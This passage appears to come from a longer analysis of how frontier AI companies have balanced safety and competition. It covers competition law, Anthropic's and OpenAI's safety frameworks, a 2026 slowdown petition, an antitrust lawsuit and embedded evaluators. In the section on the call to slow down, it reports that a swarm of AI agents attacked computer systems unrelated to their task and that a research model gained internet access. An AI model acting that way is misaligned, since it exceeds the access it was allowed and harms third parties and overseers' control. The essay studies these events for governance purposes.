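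Hua and Belfield advise each company to adopt such a clause on its own, without urging rivals to follow. When the clause takes effect, the company should preferably move its researchers to safety work without coordinating with the leader. If companies must cooperate directly, they should begin early and combine complementary skills. This advice lowers the legal risk but removes much of what made the promise useful. The charter's clause is meant for the last stages of a race, and a company that cannot ask its rival for the same promise will find it harder to build the trust that the 2019 argument depends on.

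Monitoring is easier to reconcile with competition law. If one AI company inspects another's safety work, it may learn about the other's research plans or algorithms, and that exchange of information could breach Article 101. The exemption probably won't help, because the companies could get the same benefit from an outside inspector. Hua and Belfield therefore recommend an independent inspector, such as a research institute or the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body. The inspector must be open to all developers and careful not to pass on commercial secrets. Hiring an intermediary is not protection in itself, and a European court has upheld a decision against a Swiss consultancy for helping to run a chemicals cartel.

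Even with a third party involved, an agreement between competitors to withhold research or delay a product for safety reasons could be one of the most serious kinds of breach. Hua and Belfield suggest milder alternatives, such as publishing a redacted version or sharing the work with a trusted group. They conclude that EU law should not be an insurmountable obstacle to genuine safety cooperation. That seems right for audits and voluntary standards, but much less so for a joint decision to slow down.

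### Openness about conduct and about capabilities

A different objection to openness comes from the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which disaster is usually more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. If that is right, the third strategy could make disaster more likely, and it would not be "robustly desirable".

The objection applies to openness about capabilities. The teams in Armstrong's model may learn how able their rivals are, but they choose their own level of safety without seeing anyone else's, so the model doesn't cover what happens when companies can see how careful their rivals are. In the 2019 game, news that a rival is close raises *c*, the gain from cutting corners, while news that a rival is careful raises *p*. Seeing how careful a rival is also lets a company reward care or punish carelessness.

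Askell and colleagues do not separate openness about a company's conduct from openness about its capabilities. Their list of ways to be open includes publishing the reasons for a decision, which mainly reveals conduct, and releasing a system's code, which reveals what the system can do. The precise measurement of computing power that Brundage and colleagues recommend could help rivals estimate how far ahead a company is. Hua and Belfield draw a similar distinction for legal reasons. They think companies can usually share records of past safety failures if these give no insight into future products, but they regard figures on computing power as commercially sensitive.

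In practice, a company that publishes the results of testing whether its model could help hackers reveals both its caution and the model's ability. An independent auditor could see everything and publish only whether the company had met the agreed standard. This would satisfy the lawyers and be consistent with the race model's findings, provided the companies trusted the auditor.

But secrecy about capabilities can also be dangerous, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can hide its progress has more reason to break a mutual slowdown. Companies that agreed only on safety tests could rely on an auditor to judge each other's conduct, but companies that agreed to slow down would also need a way to know how far the others had progressed.

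## How AI companies have handled safety and competition since 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded two years earlier, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. Anthropic's promises were conditional. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to protect it more strictly against misuse and theft. Anthropic also promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it could keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause.

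Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy the idea, creating what it called a "race to the top", in which companies compete to improve their safeguards instead of cutting them. Anthropic (2026) later noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Eleven other companies had one by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research group GovAI. The idea also spread into law. Under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, leading developers now have to set out how they manage catastrophic risks.

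In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explains how he thinks a race to the top works. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a careful company gains recruits even when its rivals are careless, which lowers its exposure to losses from cooperating alone. Publishing a safety framework can also raise trust, because rivals learn what a company has promised.

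The evidence for the recruiting effect is Amodei's own account, which benefits his company. The spread of the frameworks is easier to confirm, but a company can publish a framework with low standards. The new laws have a similar limit, because requiring a company to publish a plan mainly helps others see how careful it intends to be.

### Clauses about careless rivals

Anthropic's framework had an exception from the start. A footnote in the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe that AI could help prevent. As Williams and Freund describe, Anthropic widened the exception in the second version. Under that version, it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, it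 would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

OpenAI announced a similar clause in April 2025, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

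The Stag Hunt example shows why a company might want such a clause. If a company has promised to be careful whatever happens, a careless rival can leave it with a payoff of 0 in every round. With a clause about rivals, it can respond after the first round, and each company then gets 4. The clause limits both how much the careful company can lose and the careless one's advantage. A company may also promise stricter safeguards if it knows it will not have to keep them alone.

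But the company punishes its rival by becoming less careful itself, and part of the harm falls on the public. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival prevents two companies from undercutting each other endlessly, since they cannot both be the more careful one. Still, every company with such a clause can lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

The condition about overall risk makes more sense for some dangers than for others. If one model already gives detailed help with making a weapon, a second may add little risk, because an attacker can use the first. But if the danger is that developers lose control of their systems, each badly controlled system adds another chance of disaster. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Clauses like this therefore protect a careful company's position better than they protect everyone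 else. Anthropic's plan to press for regulation was a better response, because regulation can restrain careless companies.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped the implied promise to pause. Its main reason was a collective action problem: if it slowed down to add safeguards while others did not, it would fall behind, less responsible developers might lead the field, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The 2019 paper calls the potential loss from cooperating when others don't "exposure", and Anthropic thought its own was too high.

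Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had found it hard to tell when a model crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. The American government was now focused on competitiveness and growth. And some safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

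This last difficulty is only partly a collective action problem. An agreement among companies can make an expensive safeguard affordable, but if the safeguard does not yet exist, someone still has to work out how to build it. Anthropic's experience also suggests that some safeguards are much more exposed to the collective action problem than others. In May 2025 it activated its third level of protection alone, at what it called reasonable cost. This level includes filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

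The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry:

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic cannot keep acceptable | Implied promise to pause | No such promise |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Third level of protection | Keeps it, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of models by hostile states | Promise of stronger security at a later threshold | Recommendation for the industry |
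| AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Promise to show that it had made the risk acceptable | Recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety; Anthropic itself promises to pursue its published safety goals |
| Less careful rivals | May lower its safeguards | Adds stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead |
| More careful rivals | No promise to match them | Tries to match better safeguards if the cost is similar |

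The old promises were also conditional, since they made an exception for careless rivals, but the starting point has changed. In the Stag Hunt, two companies get 10 each in every round if they begin carefully and relax only if the other does, but 4 each if they begin carelessly and wait for the other to improve, although both would prefer to be careful. If every developer adopted Anthropic's new approach to the strictest safeguards, they might all wait for someone else to move first.

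The promise to match better safeguards helps a little with this. A rival that improves its own protections risks less by going first, because it can expect Anthropic to make a significant effort to follow. The promise applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence that the rival's measures work better and the cost is comparable, so it may not cover the most expensive measures.

Williams and Freund were "rather negative" about the revision at first. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use its decision as an excuse to weaken their promises. Many people had thought the promise to pause was binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them, so some now trust it less. Williams and Freund also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could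 have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

Williams and Freund defend the revision in other respects. They note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and they had always doubted that it would pause. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger costly safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including its reasons for going ahead. Williams and Freund conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. That is reasonable, but it does not build the trust that keeping the promise would have. The reports also depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

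Anthropic has since made smaller changes, which are listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). In version 3.1 (2 April), it stated more clearly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In version 3.2 (29 April), it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3 (26 May), it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. None of these versions brought back the promise to pause.

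### The call to slow down

By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to support an international system that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that a company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors.

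In an essay on AI systems that help to build their successors, which Lawfare quotes, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company in a Prisoner's Dilemma would keep going even then, to gain an advantage. A company that planned to defect would have good reason to make the same statement, but if Anthropic was sincere, it was in a Stag Hunt, and better evidence about its rivals could change what it did.

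In September, Amodei took up the petition's theme in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He urged every leading company to act as if the incident had been its own. This is an example of shared downside, much as the nuclear industry faced after Three Mile Island.

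Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI systems follow human intentions more reliably.

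Sam Altman agreed almost immediately that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

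OpenAI soon paused some work on its own. It stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). This shows that a company can pause work on its own for a short time after an accident, but it is little evidence of whether one would slow down for a year, which would cost much more.

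### The lawsuit and the antitrust waiver

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. In *Buist v. Anthropic* they allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. They say this made their subscriptions less valuable. They are suing on behalf of a wider class of customers and want a court order to stop the conduct, as well as triple damages.

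The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and that Altman accepted it in his reply. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite these statements as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. Hua and Belfield had warned in 2021 that regulators might treat a series of similar public promises as an agreement, and the plaintiffs make much the same argument under American law.

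The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The weakest part of their case may be the claim that the companies had an agreement. Several executives said in public that AI should slow down, and their companies worked together on safety, but neither fact proves that the companies agreed on a pace. Even so, the suit could discourage cooperation by reducing the shared upside, since a company that expects to pay damages for cooperating gains less from it.

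Amodei wants a narrow waiver, under which governments would permit the companies' safety talks but would not have to join them. Lawfare published a similar case for clearer legal protection, on the grounds that both real and imagined antitrust risks deter useful work between companies. An American waiver would not resolve the issue in Europe. Constantin points out that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies there must judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify for one.

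The critics do not want the industry to set its own limits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to organise safety talks until the US government takes the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leading company, whether or not its chief executive was sincere.

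An antitrust waiver that lets AI companies talk to each other about safety seems easier to justify than one that lets them agree to slow down. Companies need to talk to compare test results or warn each other about accidents, and the public can benefit even if they compete as hard as before. If they agree to slow down, customers lose something immediately, and the companies have an obvious temptation to use safety as an excuse to compete less. A government agency that had to approve each agreement, and could end it, would reduce that danger.

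The 2019 paper offers only limited support for such an agreement. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wanted companies to keep investing in safety while they competed, and a company that delays a model until testing is finished is clearly doing that. Amodei could add that if safety research cannot keep up with progress, however much companies spend on it, slowing down is the only way to develop AI responsibly. But a common limit on progress also binds a company whose systems are already safe enough, and it restricts the competition that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wanted to preserve. Such a limit is closer to OpenAI's promise to stop competing near the end of the race, which they cited with interest but did not make the model for ordinary cooperation.

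### Evaluators, governments and the three authors

The American government chose a lighter approach. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Such an accord may raise trust a little, but it hardly changes what a company gains by cutting corners.

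The evaluators have made more difference. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, as it explained in *An update on independent evaluators*. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

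METR now works inside two direct competitors. It can judge how careful each one is without passing on either company's commercial secrets, a role close to that of the independent inspector Hua and Belfield recommended. This is probably the clearest improvement in trust since 2019. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, but Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. METR cannot fine a company for the problems it reports.

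In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. This partly answers the complaint that Anthropic was not pressing hard enough for regulation. The proposal is a list of principles, and how much it would constrain Anthropic depends on details it leaves open.

Most recently, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a *Joint statement* on weaknesses in cryptography that they had found with AI. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause in the research. As with GPT-2, the companies held back something that others might misuse. This time two rivals acted together, so neither had to worry that the other would gain attention by publishing first.

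OpenAI's promise to stop competing no longer offers rivals much reassurance, since the company left it out of its April 2026 principles. Under the proposals from that autumn, every leading company would slow down instead, and none would have to stop competing.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield have since worked on different parts of the problem. Askell moved to Anthropic and became the main author of the constitution the company uses to train its Claude models. In the January 2026 version, she and her colleagues write that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and later founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Hadfield has concentrated on the role of government. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), she and Jack Clark propose that governments license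 private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The regulators would compete for customers but lose their licences if they failed to achieve the results the government had set.
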